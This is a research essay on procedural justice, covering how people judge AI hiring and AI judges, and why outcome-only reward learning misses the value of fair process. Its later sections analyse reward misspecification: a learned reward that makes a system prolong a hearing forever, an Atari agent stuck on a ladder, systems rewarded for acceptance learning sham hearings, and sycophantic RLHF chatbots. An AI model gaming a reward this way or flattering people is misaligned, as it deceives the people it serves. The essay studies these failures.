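A defendant can experience discrimination and still identify with the authority's group. He may think of himself as fully Dutch and resent discrimination for that very reason. A defendant who is unsure whether the country accepts him may even pay closer attention to how a judge treats him. The Dutch survey didn't measure identification, so it doesn't test the group-value model's predictions about identification.

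The evidence on identification overlaps with the evidence on power distance. *Cultural Values and Authority Relations* (Tyler, Lind and Huo, 2000) reports four studies of how people weigh treatment and outcomes when judging an authority. In one, 305 employees in the United States, more than a third of them Asian American, described a recent experience with a supervisor. The coefficients measure how strongly treatment and outcomes each predicted willingness to accept the supervisor's decision.

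| Employees | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low power distance | .71 | .22 |
| High power distance | .31 | .59 |

The contrast is large for people living in the same country. But the data come from the same project that Huo, Smith and colleagues used in 1996 to show that treatment matters more to people who identify with the authority's group. Tyler and colleagues suggest that people with low power distance feel a closer personal connection to authorities. If so, power distance and identification may be partly the same influence. An analysis including both would help show whether they have separate effects.

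People who want to be consulted may also work for supervisors who consult them, so a survey cannot separate the effect of their values from that of their workplace.

### What could vary and what seems common

The evidence is consistent with a shared concern for fair treatment, with people differing in what they consider fair and how much it matters to them. The evidence for differences in how much it matters is weaker than it first appears. Students in China and Mexico may have reacted less strongly because they saw less exclusion in the same behaviour. The results from Accra and Lahore may reflect what the police are like as much as what people value. Differences in existing police practice could also explain why the Scottish and Turkish trials did not simply reproduce the Queensland results.

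Some people may also care little about certain parts of a fair process. Voice had almost no link to the attitudes of Guangzhou employees with high power distance. They may still have cared about honesty or consistency, which that study didn't measure.

To find out why the effect of fair process varies between countries, researchers could show people in several countries the same filmed hearings, with equally unwelcome decisions. They would ask whether the official had listened, then how fair he had been, then whether viewers would accept the decision. If viewers in different countries disagreed about whether he had listened, they would be interpreting his behaviour differently. If they agreed that he had ignored the applicant but disagreed about whether this was unfair, they would have different standards of fairness. If they agreed on both but only some rejected the decision, fairness would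 matter more to some than to others. The questions would have to mean the same thing in each language. To find out whether people in different countries would give up as much for a fair process, researchers would have to offer them a real choice.

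## How people judge decisions made by AI

Many employers now use AI to screen job applications, and some of these systems reject applicants before a person reads their applications. An employer could defend such a system if it rejects few good candidates, but applicants may also care who decides and what they can do about a rejection. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this on 1,919 US job seekers, after publicly posting their hypotheses and analysis plan.

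### Eight choices between hiring systems

The researchers used a *conjoint* design, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. Each participant saw two hiring systems side by side, picked the one he or she would rather face, and did this eight times with new pairs. The systems varied in six features:

- who decides: the AI alone, a human choosing among the applicants whom the AI lets through, or a human who sees the AI's suggestions
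- the error rate, meaning the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejects (10, 20 or 30 percent)
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can appeal, so that a human reviews a rejection
- whether they can opt out and have a human evaluate them from the start
- whether an independent body audits the system for bias.

A computer set each feature at random, so systems with an appeal had about the same error rates, audits and other features as systems without one. Any difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from the appeal. Participants chose systems with an appeal 57.9 percent of the time and systems without one 42.3 percent of the time, so the appeal raised the rate by 15.6 percentage points.

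| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance that participants chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human takes part in the decision | 0.272 |
| Applicants can appeal | 0.156 |
| Applicants can opt out | 0.129 |
| Applicants get an explanation | 0.128 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 0.068 |

On average, participants were roughly indifferent between a system that involved a human and wrongly rejected 30 percent of qualified applicants, the highest rate tested, and one in which the AI decided alone and wrongly rejected 10 percent. This comparison comes close to the trade-off test, though nobody's application was at stake. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these effects as exact rates of exchange. The average can also mislead, because a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

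### Is an appeal worth more when errors are common?

The effect of an appeal on participants' choices was 0.150 at the lowest error rate and practically the same at the highest. If people want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should want it more in a system that makes more mistakes. Suppose participants think that appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections. An appeal would then save 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at an error rate of 10 percent, and 15 in every 100 at 30 percent. Each percentage point of error changed participants' choices by about 0.014, so the effect of an appeal should rise from about 0.07 to 0.21.

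A study can fail to detect a real difference, so the researchers used an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They decided in advance that a feature's effect would have to change by at least 0.05 between the lowest and highest error rates to matter. For appeals, the estimated change was 0.001, with a 90 percent interval from −0.020 to 0.022, well within that limit. The opt-out and the bias audit also passed the test, as did explanation in a separate analysis.

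The error-correction theory predicts that human involvement will have a larger effect when the error rate is higher, but the results did not show this. The effect was 0.285 at an error rate of 10 percent, 0.289 at 20 percent and 0.239 at 30 percent. The fall was not significant in another standard statistical model, so it may mean little.

A human who sees the AI's suggestions can accept a good application that the AI would have rejected, but a human who sees only the applications that the AI let through cannot. Participants preferred the human who sees everything by only 0.030, and this preference did not grow as errors became more common.

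The size of the appeal effect also suggests that people value appeals for more than correcting mistakes. By the same rough arithmetic, eliminating every wrongful rejection from a system with a 10 percent error rate would be worth about 0.14. Participants valued having an appeal procedure at 0.150, even though no such procedure could correct every wrongful rejection.

### Other readings of the appeal result

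These results fit the idea that people value an appeal partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect, as Tyler's relational model suggests. But they could also come from applicants who care only about getting the job. These applicants may suspect that an employer with a careless screening system also handles appeals carelessly. As the system's error rate rose, appeals would have more mistakes to correct, but applicants would trust them less, and the two effects could cancel out. Applicants may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests.

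An appeal also gives a second chance to people the system was right to reject. An applicant who doubts her own qualifications might hope that a human reader will be more generous, no matter how many qualified people the system turns away.

Another possible explanation is that people who compare six-row tables eight times just add up the attractive features, without considering how an appeal and an error rate work together. An appeal would then have the same effect whatever their reason for wanting one. The results barely changed when the researchers excluded people who had rushed or given repetitive answers, but careful people can use this shortcut too.

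The appeals in the survey also took no time or money. A real appeal takes time and may fail, and participants were not told how often appeals succeeded. Stating the success rate would make the survey a better test. If participants valued an appeal that succeeds 1% of the time almost as much as one that succeeds 40% of the time, it would be hard to explain their choices by the mistakes that appeals correct.

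Employers can't tell from the number of applications whether people think they have the right to use AI to make hiring decisions. On a five-point scale, participants' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that such employers have this right averaged 2.85. About 8 percent doubted the right but intended to apply anyway.

### Earlier research on algorithmic decisions

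Most earlier studies kept the system's performance fixed or asked people to judge decisions about somebody else. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues found that the style of an explanation mattered mainly when people could compare several styles. The hiring survey's results may also depend on comparison, since it showed people two systems side by side. A real applicant usually faces one system and might not notice that it lacks an audit.

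In a 2019 laboratory study, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had an algorithm divide goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's standards of fairness did not make it seem fairer, and explaining the division had mixed effects. Letting the group adjust the division did make it seem fairer. Thibaut and Walker would call this decision control, and it could improve the outcome as well as the process.

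Research on hiring and performance reviews has focused on whether an algorithm can take an individual into account. David Newman and colleagues (2020) found that even when an algorithm removes group bias, people may think its decision is unfair if it overlooks personal circumstances. Work by Jinseok Chun and colleagues (2024) similarly suggests that people miss respectful treatment and individual consideration when an algorithm evaluates them.

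In a loan scenario, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found that people valued explanations and the chance to contest a decision, but that adding a human supervisor did not make the process seem fairer. Human involvement had a large effect in the hiring survey, where the human made the decision instead of only supervising. People may care about who has the final say rather than whether a human is involved.

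A 2022 study by Anne-Marie Nussberger and her team had results closer to the error-correction theory. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that people valued being able to understand an AI's decisions at every level of accuracy, but rated this as less important when the AI was more accurate. The results may differ because job seekers have more at stake than these participants, who were judging many uses of AI from the outside, or because people answer differently when they rate a feature than when they choose between systems.

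### A hearing before an AI judge

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) studied whether a hearing makes a decision seem fairer when an AI is the judge. Americans recruited online read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail before a drugs trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version, so differences in participants' judgments could not be due to the outcome.

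The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm used them to assess his credibility and emotions. The researchers described both kinds of judge as highly accurate.

The first experiment, in 2020, had 1,710 participants. The second, in 2021, had 5,086 and used only the bail story. On a seven-point scale, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair in 2020 and 0.58 points less fair in 2021. The table shows how much a hearing or understandable reasoning raised the fairness ratings of each kind of judge.

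| Gain in rated fairness | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing (2020) | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Hearing (2021) | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Understandable reasoning (2020) | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Understandable reasoning (2021) | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Chen and colleagues stress that a hearing before an algorithm had some meaning for participants, and that hearings raised ratings of human and AI judges by amounts that did not differ significantly. The second point is less secure, because a hearing helped the human judge more in both experiments. Averaged with more weight on the larger experiment, the difference is roughly 0.17 points, on the edge of statistical significance. It seems safest to conclude that people value a hearing before an AI judge, but possibly less than one before a human.

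The researchers also propose *algorithmic offsetting*, which means adding other fair procedures to make up for the absence of a human judge. In 2021, participants rated an AI judge with a hearing and understandable reasoning about as fair as a human judge with neither. This could matter where people now get no hearing because human judges are too expensive. But the comparison favors the AI judge, and a human court that already holds hearings would still seem fairer.

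To explain the gap, the researchers asked participants what they thought of the judge. Perceived accuracy statistically accounted for 29 percent of the gap and thoroughness for 27 percent. The judge's understanding of John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and John's opportunity to voice his arguments for only 2 percent. The researchers infer that the gap may close as people learn that algorithms are accurate.

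There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Participants who disliked the idea of an AI judge may have rated its accuracy lower for that reason, and none of the questions asked whether the judge had treated John with respect. The hiring survey also counts against the explanation, because it stated an error rate for every system and participants still strongly preferred those with a human. However, some may not have believed the figures, or may have thought that a system's overall accuracy was a poor guide to their own case.

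### Human approval with little scrutiny

Most courts and agencies would use AI to advise an official, who could study its recommendation carefully or approve it in seconds. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) compared human, algorithmic and hybrid decisions in two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. In the hybrid process, a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. This closed the human–AI fairness gap even when the human gave the case minimal scrutiny.

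The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. People with more reason to distrust human judges may be less reassured by a human signature, much as voice made little difference to the Swedish students whose supervisor had a reputation for bias.

Two other studies partly agree. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones and thought AI judges less fair. But with 264 participants and three kinds of judge, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate difference between hybrid and human decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, asked about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. They found that fairness scores depended on how much the human did. Fully automated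 decisions scored lowest, and machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement scored highest.

Nominal human oversight can make a flawed automated process look legitimate, a danger that Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call *human-washing*. It resembles sham voice. Even genuine human review does not always improve decisions. According to Wang and colleagues, research shows that reviewers may defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check, or make decisions less accurate when they intervene.

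### Systems that hold a conversation

The AI judge in the 2020 and 2021 stories only transcribed what John said. Newer systems can ask follow-up questions and respond to the answers, which might make people feel more heard.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested such systems in a preregistered experiment with 746 Americans. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety, such as limits on government surveillance. Each participant went through three procedures in random order, with a different topic each time:

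- The participant joined a written discussion with four AI agents, which played the parts of other people.
- An AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for him or her in a discussion with other agents.
- A single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget itself, taking account of four simulated interviews as well.

Participants were most satisfied when they took part themselves (7.6 out of 10), less so when an agent spoke for them (6.9), and least with the single AI (6.1). Their ratings of procedural justice did not differ significantly between the first two. Compared with the single AI, these ratings were 0.30 standard deviations higher when participants spoke for themselves and 0.25 higher when an agent did. People seem to have enjoyed taking part more than being represented, without thinking it much fairer.

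Participants had a say under all three procedures, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people value being heard by a machine. The decision also wasn't about the participants, and the budgets could differ between procedures, so the experiment didn't hold the outcome constant. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI systems, although the preregistration limits how much this could affect the analysis.

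In simulations without human participants, AI agents got budgets closer to what the people they represented wanted if those people told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. This is a problem for equal treatment, because someone who knows how to instruct an agent could have more influence than a neighbour who doesn't.

*Voice AI in Firms*, a 2025 working paper by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, describes a field experiment with 70,000 people applying for real jobs at a recruitment firm. Some had an interview with a human recruiter, some with an AI voice agent, and some could choose. Of those who could choose, 78 percent picked the AI. Applicants in the AI group rated their interviews about as highly as those in the human group did, and 12 percent more of them got job offers.

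Human recruiters made every hiring decision in this study, whether a person or the AI did the interview. This fits the hiring survey's results if people are happy to talk to a machine as long as a person decides. Applicants may also have chosen the AI for convenience or because they hoped it would be more lenient. Those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people value speaking to an AI that has already made its decision. Such an experiment would be the closest equivalent to the 1990 study of work goals, and would help show whether being heard by a machine matters to people even when it can't change the decision.

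### Which parts of a fair process can AI supply?

Consistency should be the easiest part of fair process for AI to provide. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato predicted that computers would reach the same result on the same facts, whatever a litigant's race or wealth, unless someone programmed them to be biased. Researchers can check an algorithm by changing only the defendant's race and running the case again, which they can't reliably do with a human judge. But an algorithm can learn bias from past decisions, and systems that work with ordinary language may respond differently when the same facts are worded differently.

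People may approve of consistency less than its supporters expect, as in Tyler's Chicago survey. Work by Newman and Chun suggests that people resent a system that treats them like everyone else when they think their case is special. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that a system can meet a mathematical definition of fairness and still fail to treat people respectfully, explain its decisions adequately or give them a right to contest the result.

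People also disagree about what neutrality requires. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 participants, who broadly approved of algorithms that treat demographic groups alike. But liberals rated a hiring algorithm that favored historically marginalized groups as positively as an equal-treatment one, while conservatives rated it as negatively as one that favored privileged groups.

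AI could make decisions much easier to explain. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies could replace standard refusal letters with individual ones, for instance telling a disability claimant which jobs the agency thinks she can still do. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, report that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. But a system can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the decision. A claimant given such an explanation would waste her appeal arguing against the wrong reasons. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base the right to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision.

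Respect is the most disputed part. A feature in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges only compute, and so cannot make people feel that someone has listened to their argument. The experiments with John Smith suggest that people see some value in a hearing before an algorithm, although the participants only read about John and were not in his position themselves. Older research shows that people often apply social rules to computers, such as rating a computer's performance more gently when the request comes from that computer.

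The group-value model gives a different reason for doubt. A program's politeness is little evidence of the homeowner's standing in the town, since the program would be just as polite to anyone. She may learn more from the town's decision to use a program at all, and conclude that the town didn't think she was worth an official's time.

Researchers could test whether people object to AI screening itself or to being treated unequally by telling some applicants for junior jobs that the AI screens everyone, and others that it screens only junior candidates while humans review the rest. The AI and its error rate would be the same for both groups. If only the second group felt insulted, the unequal treatment would be the cause. If both groups objected equally, they would probably be objecting to the AI itself.

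### Legal rights to a human decision

European law already gives people some of the features in the hiring survey. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, for instance when a person has explicitly consented, but she can then ask for a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. These rights combine voice with what Leventhal called correctability.

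The EU's AI Act classifies specified recruitment systems as high-risk and requires companies to ensure human oversight of them, but it does not give applicants a right to a second review. It does entitle people to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, The National Law Review reported that month. For recruitment systems, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

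New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a bias audit of certain hiring tools and to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one. In the survey, the audit was the feature that mattered least to job seekers, and being able to opt out mattered about twice as much.

Popularity is a poor guide to what a law should require. Few applicants could detect discrimination from their own rejection, but an audit of thousands of cases might expose it. Wang and colleagues accept that preferences don't settle whether a law is adequate, but they argue that an audit or an overseer does not replace a right that the applicant can use herself.

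Human-washing, or giving a person a token role in an AI's decision, is a difficulty for both European laws. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, such a decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, but an applicant can rarely tell whether the person who signed her rejection read her file. Authorities could publish how often reviewers overturn the AI's recommendation and how long they spend on each case. Researchers could then show people these figures and test whether a human signature still makes the decision seem fair.

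## What the findings mean for AI that learns values from outcomes

The researchers included appeals among the features in the hiring survey, so job seekers could show that they wanted an appeal. A system that learns people's values from results alone has to infer them from who was hired and how well they did, with no data on appeals.

In *reinforcement learning*, a common way to train AI, a system takes actions that move it from one state of the world to another, and training pushes it towards whatever earns the most reward. A history of states *s* and actions *a* looks like this:

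*h* = (*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂, *a*₂, …, *s*ₜ)

An *end-state reward* depends only on the last state, *s*ₜ, of a history *h*, so *R*(*h*) = *f*(*s*ₜ). A *history-based reward*, *U*(*h*), can depend on any part of the history. Outcome-only value learning fits *f* to people's judgments and ignores everything before the last state.

### Three histories with the same ending

The 1990 experiment on work goals shows what an end-state reward misses. Every student ended up with a goal of 10 schedules.

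| History | Final goal | Fairness of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of 10 assigned | 10 | 2.43 |
| Goal of 10 assigned, student comments, goal of 10 repeated | 10 | 3.15 |
| Goal of 12 proposed, student comments, goal of 10 assigned | 10 | 3.70 |

*f* gives a goal of 10 the same score in all three histories. If the groups were the same size, the best single score would be the average, 3.09, which is 0.66 too high for the first group and 0.61 too low for the third. For acceptance of the goal, the best single score would be 5.31, almost a full point too high for the students who never spoke. Testing more students wouldn't reduce these errors.

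Because the three histories have the same score, any small disadvantage decides between them. A system trained on *f* would assign the goal without listening to anyone, since listening takes time and doesn't raise the score.

A history-based reward can match the averages exactly if each history gets its own score. But this doesn't explain the averages, because three scores cannot separate the effect of speaking early from that of winning a lower goal.

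### Hearings and permits in the same data

Learning from outcomes is hardest to correct when good processes and good results usually occur together. Suppose a town asks permit applicants to rate how it handled their cases on a scale from 0 to 10. Officials held a hearing when they were inclined to grant a permit and sent a letter when they weren't. Applicants who got a hearing and a permit gave a 10, and those who got neither gave a 2.

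Let *H* be 1 if there was a hearing and *G* be 1 if the town granted the permit. The learner fits

rating = 2 + *aH* + *bG*

and finds only that *a* + *b* = 8. The table gives three of the many pairs of weights that fit.

| What applicants value | *a* | *b* | Hearing and permit | Neither | Permit without a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the permit | 0 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
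| Only the hearing | 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The three explanations differ only in the last column, which describes a case that never occurred in the data. Suppose the town installs a system that can tell without a hearing which applications to grant, and that a hearing costs the equivalent of 3 points. An outcome-only learner has no column for hearings, so it attributes all 8 points to the permit. Its predicted score is 10 without a hearing and 10 − 3 = 7 with one, so it drops the hearings. If applicants value both the permit and the hearing, as in the second row, a permit without a hearing is worth only 5 to them. The town then loses 2 points on every permit, while the learned score rises by 3.

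Recording the hearings would not be enough, because the data would still fit every row and the choice of row would depend on a technical default. For example, a common method that favors small weights would split the 8 points equally, and the system would keep the hearings only because of that default.

A few exceptions in the data would help, but the learner would need many cases. Suppose half the applicants get hearings, half get permits, and 99 percent get both or neither. A learner that records both would need about 25 times as many cases to estimate *a* as precisely as it could if hearings and permits were unrelated. A learner that records only permits would converge on a weight of about 7.9 for permits instead of the true 3, and more cases would not correct the error.

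The town could learn more from a small experiment that granted permits with and without hearings. This is the fixed-outcome test again.

The town could also ask people for their reasons. In an example from *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a user writes to a chatbot in nonsense words, and both possible replies politely ask for clarification. A preference for one reply fits several explanations, which would teach a system very different principles. The paper proposes learning from people's stated reasons as well as their choices. That should help, although stated reasons can mislead too, as MacCoun warned about litigants who said winning mattered little to them.

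### When the hearing was only a means

A learner can also make the reverse mistake and reward hearings for their own sake when people wanted them only for the results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show how this can happen in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. When people compare two short clips of behavior, they consider what will probably happen next. Someone might prefer a clip of a hearing to a clip of an empty office only because a hearing usually leads to a permit. Standard methods treat that preference as a judgment of only what is in the clip, so it counts as evidence that people value hearings for their own sake.

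If we adapt Marklund and colleagues' example to the town, we can see how much harm a small error can do. The reward is 0 on a day with no open case, −1 on a day of hearings, and 100 for granting a permit. On each day with no open case, there is a 1 percent chance that one will arrive. A system that decides each case promptly averages about 0.97 a day. Suppose the learned reward mistakenly gives a hearing day +5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, deciding promptly averages about 1.03 a day, and never closing the hearing earns 5. The system therefore keeps one hearing going forever, at a true reward of −1 a day, the worst result possible.

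This depends on the hearing being easy to prolong and on permits being rare. A town would also notice a hearing that never ended, and Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for a simple case of this kind. But they describe a similar case from an earlier study of Atari games, where an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder it needed to climb and then stayed at the top. Limiting hearings to one day would stop the loop, but the system would still hold hearings that nobody valued.

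### Rewarding the feeling of fairness

An obvious remedy is to reward the system for how fairly people feel it has treated them, or for how readily they accept its decisions, but the 1990 results suggest that it could then learn to fix the goal, invite comments and ignore them. Most of the gain in acceptance came from merely listening to students after the decision. Consulting them beforehand and lowering the goal added only 0.26 points. Fixing the goal and ignoring comments scores highest if an employer counts two lost schedules as worse than 0.26 points of acceptance.

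The experimenter admitted that the goal was final, but training a system only on acceptance doesn't reward that openness. If people accept a decision more readily when they think their comments might still count, training will reward the system for giving them that impression.

Something similar already happens with chatbots. Developers often train them by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare responses and a model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The raters can see how a response treats the user, so the training draws on more than end results, but it still rewards responses that people like. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did, including when users mentioned manipulation or deception. This flattery made users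 trust the models more and left users less willing to repair conflicts with other people. *Position* (2026), an argument for optimizing language models for well-being, calls such flattery a predictable result of training on short-term approval.

These findings show that people can give high ratings to treatment that serves them badly. But flattering someone about a quarrel is different from pretending to consider her evidence, so the findings don't show that an AI judge would hold sham hearings.

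Collecting ratings over a longer period might help, because Folger found that voice backfires when bad outcomes keep following it. But a claimant who deals with an agency only once may never learn whether her statement made a difference. A better check would be to rerun the system without each claimant's statement, or with a different one, and count how often the decision changes. This is much easier with software than with a human judge. The right rate isn't obvious, since many statements contain nothing that should change the decision, but a rate of zero over thousands of cases would be hard to defend.

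### Is the value of process just a good feeling?

Someone might object that the homeowner values the hearing only because it makes her feel respected. Feelings are outcomes, so on this view a system could learn from outcomes alone as long as it counted feelings among them.

This wouldn't help the learner in the permit example, which had no data on feelings. It also leads to the problem of sham hearings. If only the feeling matters, a convincing pretence is as good as a real hearing, and better if it costs less.

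Some of the evidence suggests that people care about more than how a process makes them feel. A chance to be heard by a supervisor with a reputation for bias did almost nothing to reduce the Swedish students' wish to protest, and the employees Bies surveyed cared whether a manager's explanation was sincere. People in both studies seem to have been judging what the authority was really doing. The objection could still hold if suspicion merely spoils the feeling, and these studies can't rule that out.

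A more direct test would be to ask people to choose in advance between two boards that would leave them feeling equally respected, only one of which would read their evidence. Anyone who values only the feeling should be indifferent. If people would give up something to get the board that reads their evidence, even though they couldn't tell the difference afterward, then they want the process itself and treat feeling respected only as a sign that they got it.

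The objection may still be partly right, because the comfort people get from a courteous hearing is a real benefit that a system could reasonably count.

### Adding the process to the outcome

A stronger objection is that the town described its outcomes too narrowly. It could replace "permit granted" with "permit granted after a hearing", just as Sen's comprehensive outcomes include how a result came about. If the final state includes a complete record of the past, an end-state reward can do everything a history-based reward can. The ratings in the 1990 experiment would then not rule out giving the system a utility function.

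Most reinforcement learning adds up a separate reward for each step, which depends only on the current state and action. This *Markov reward* can give credit for a hearing when it happens. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks and environments, no Markov reward ranks the acceptable ways of behaving above the unacceptable ones. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

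Leventhal's criterion of consistency can have the same form. Suppose the board may hear both Ana and Ben or neither of them, but must not hear only one. The total reward is the reward for how it treats Ana plus the reward for how it treats Ben, so

(both heard) + (neither heard) = (only Ana heard) + (only Ben heard).

The two consistent policies together contain the same four rewards as the two inconsistent ones: those for hearing Ana, not hearing Ana, hearing Ben, and not hearing Ben. The two totals are therefore equal, so it is impossible for both consistent policies to score higher than both inconsistent ones.

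The board can solve this by recording in Ben's file how it treated Ana and earning a reward for treating him the same way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) mentions that adding information to the state like this resolves one of Abel and colleagues' examples. The *reward machine* is a general tool for this. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that it keeps just enough memory of the past to turn a history-based reward into an ordinary one.

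Random choice raises a similar problem. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. If the three moves are equally good, always playing rock is just as good as mixing them. A town that wants its system to choose fairly between Ana and Ben would therefore have to make the coin toss an action with its own reward.

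Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and found that Markov rewards nearly always failed to express some of them. Random sets aren't much like human norms, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often Markov rewards would fail to express real ideas of fairness. The problem doesn't always arise, since a town that simply wants everyone to have a hearing can reward each hearing.

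*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes later work proving that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth condition about time. The objection is therefore largely right about what a reward can represent. In practice, however, the board could fix the problem with Ana and Ben only because somebody already knew that consistency mattered.

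### Choosing what to record

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method in which designers break a task into its basic objectives, find measurable variables for them, and only later ask people about their preferences to set the weights. If nobody thinks of being heard as an objective at the start, people's later answers can't give it a weight.

Recording everything doesn't solve this. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each case allow more than a million combinations, and most would never appear in the data. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that an unrestricted utility function over histories can fit any behavior. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples better, or she may want to do exactly what she just did and nothing else. Learning a reward machine from behavior has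 a similar problem, because several different machines can make the same policy optimal (*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, 2026).

Designers therefore have to choose what to record about a process, and small differences in that choice matter. A town that records only the hearings it held can't distinguish an applicant who declined a hearing from one who was never offered one. In Avery's experiment, having the opportunity mattered more than using it, so the town should probably record whether it offered a hearing. It would still need some measure of whether the board listened.

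Two recent attempts to build procedural fairness into AI define it in ways that have little to do with listening. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for preserving different groups' preferences when training a reward model, so that the majority's don't override the rest. In a controlled test, its method narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. That is a worthwhile gain, but it concerns how well the model serves each group, which is close to distributive justice.

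In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) define procedural fairness as an equal share in the decision. Suppose three residents must share one plot of land. Two want a park, one wants a playground, and each gets 1 point if their choice wins and 0 otherwise. Always choosing the park gives the highest total, 2 points. The procedurally fair policy chooses the park with probability 2/3 and the playground with probability 1/3, for an average total of about 1.67. Caiata and colleagues prove that their definition can conflict with outcome-based ones, so designers have to choose between values.

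They motivate the definition with a story from Lind and Tyler about a woman who left traffic court angry because the judge had dismissed her ticket without hearing her evidence. But their formula would not capture her complaint. It measures a person's share in a decision by how likely the system is to choose her favorite option, and if the options are "dismiss" and "convict", the court chose hers. The formula could reflect her anger only if the designers had made "dismiss after hearing her" a separate option, and even then it would measure decision control rather than the process control she wanted.

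### From what people value to what a system should do

Even if designers found the right features and measured accurately how much people care about each, they would still have to decide how much weight the system should give them. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 disability claims a year. One system decides from the files and gets 5 percent of claims wrong. Another gives everyone a hearing, which leaves less time for checking medical records, and gets 8 percent wrong. A survey might show that most claimants prefer the second system, but that wouldn't settle whether the agency may decide 300 more claims wrongly so that everyone can speak.

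If all the claimants knew the odds and chose the hearings before anyone knew whose claims would be decided wrongly, that would be a good argument for holding the hearings. But some claimants would probably disagree, and the errors might fall mostly on people with complicated illnesses, who could have predicted that their claims were more at risk.

Some preferences about process also deserve no weight. A claimant may feel respected only by an official of his own race. Other people may ask for too little because they have never had much. A system fitted to the answers of the Guangzhou employees with high power distance would stop consulting them, but it's far from clear that an employer owes them less of a say because they don't seem to mind.

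Someone can also accept all the psychology and still think that only outcomes matter morally. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), on choosing metrics for assessing AI, notes that if procedures are just only because of their results, a separate measure of procedural justice is unnecessary. Evidence that people care about hearings can't refute this view, because its defenders can say that people are mistaken about what justice requires. But defenders who also care about people's welfare have to count the distress of those who go unheard.

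Researchers also debate how far AI should rely on preferences at all. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes developers for substituting preferences for values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that a ranking of options doesn't show why a person holds it, and that attempts to filter out bad preferences have to rely on moral concepts from elsewhere. Both criticisms apply here, since people could prefer hearings because they believe in equal respect, hope to win or dislike machines, and these reasons may not deserve equal weight.

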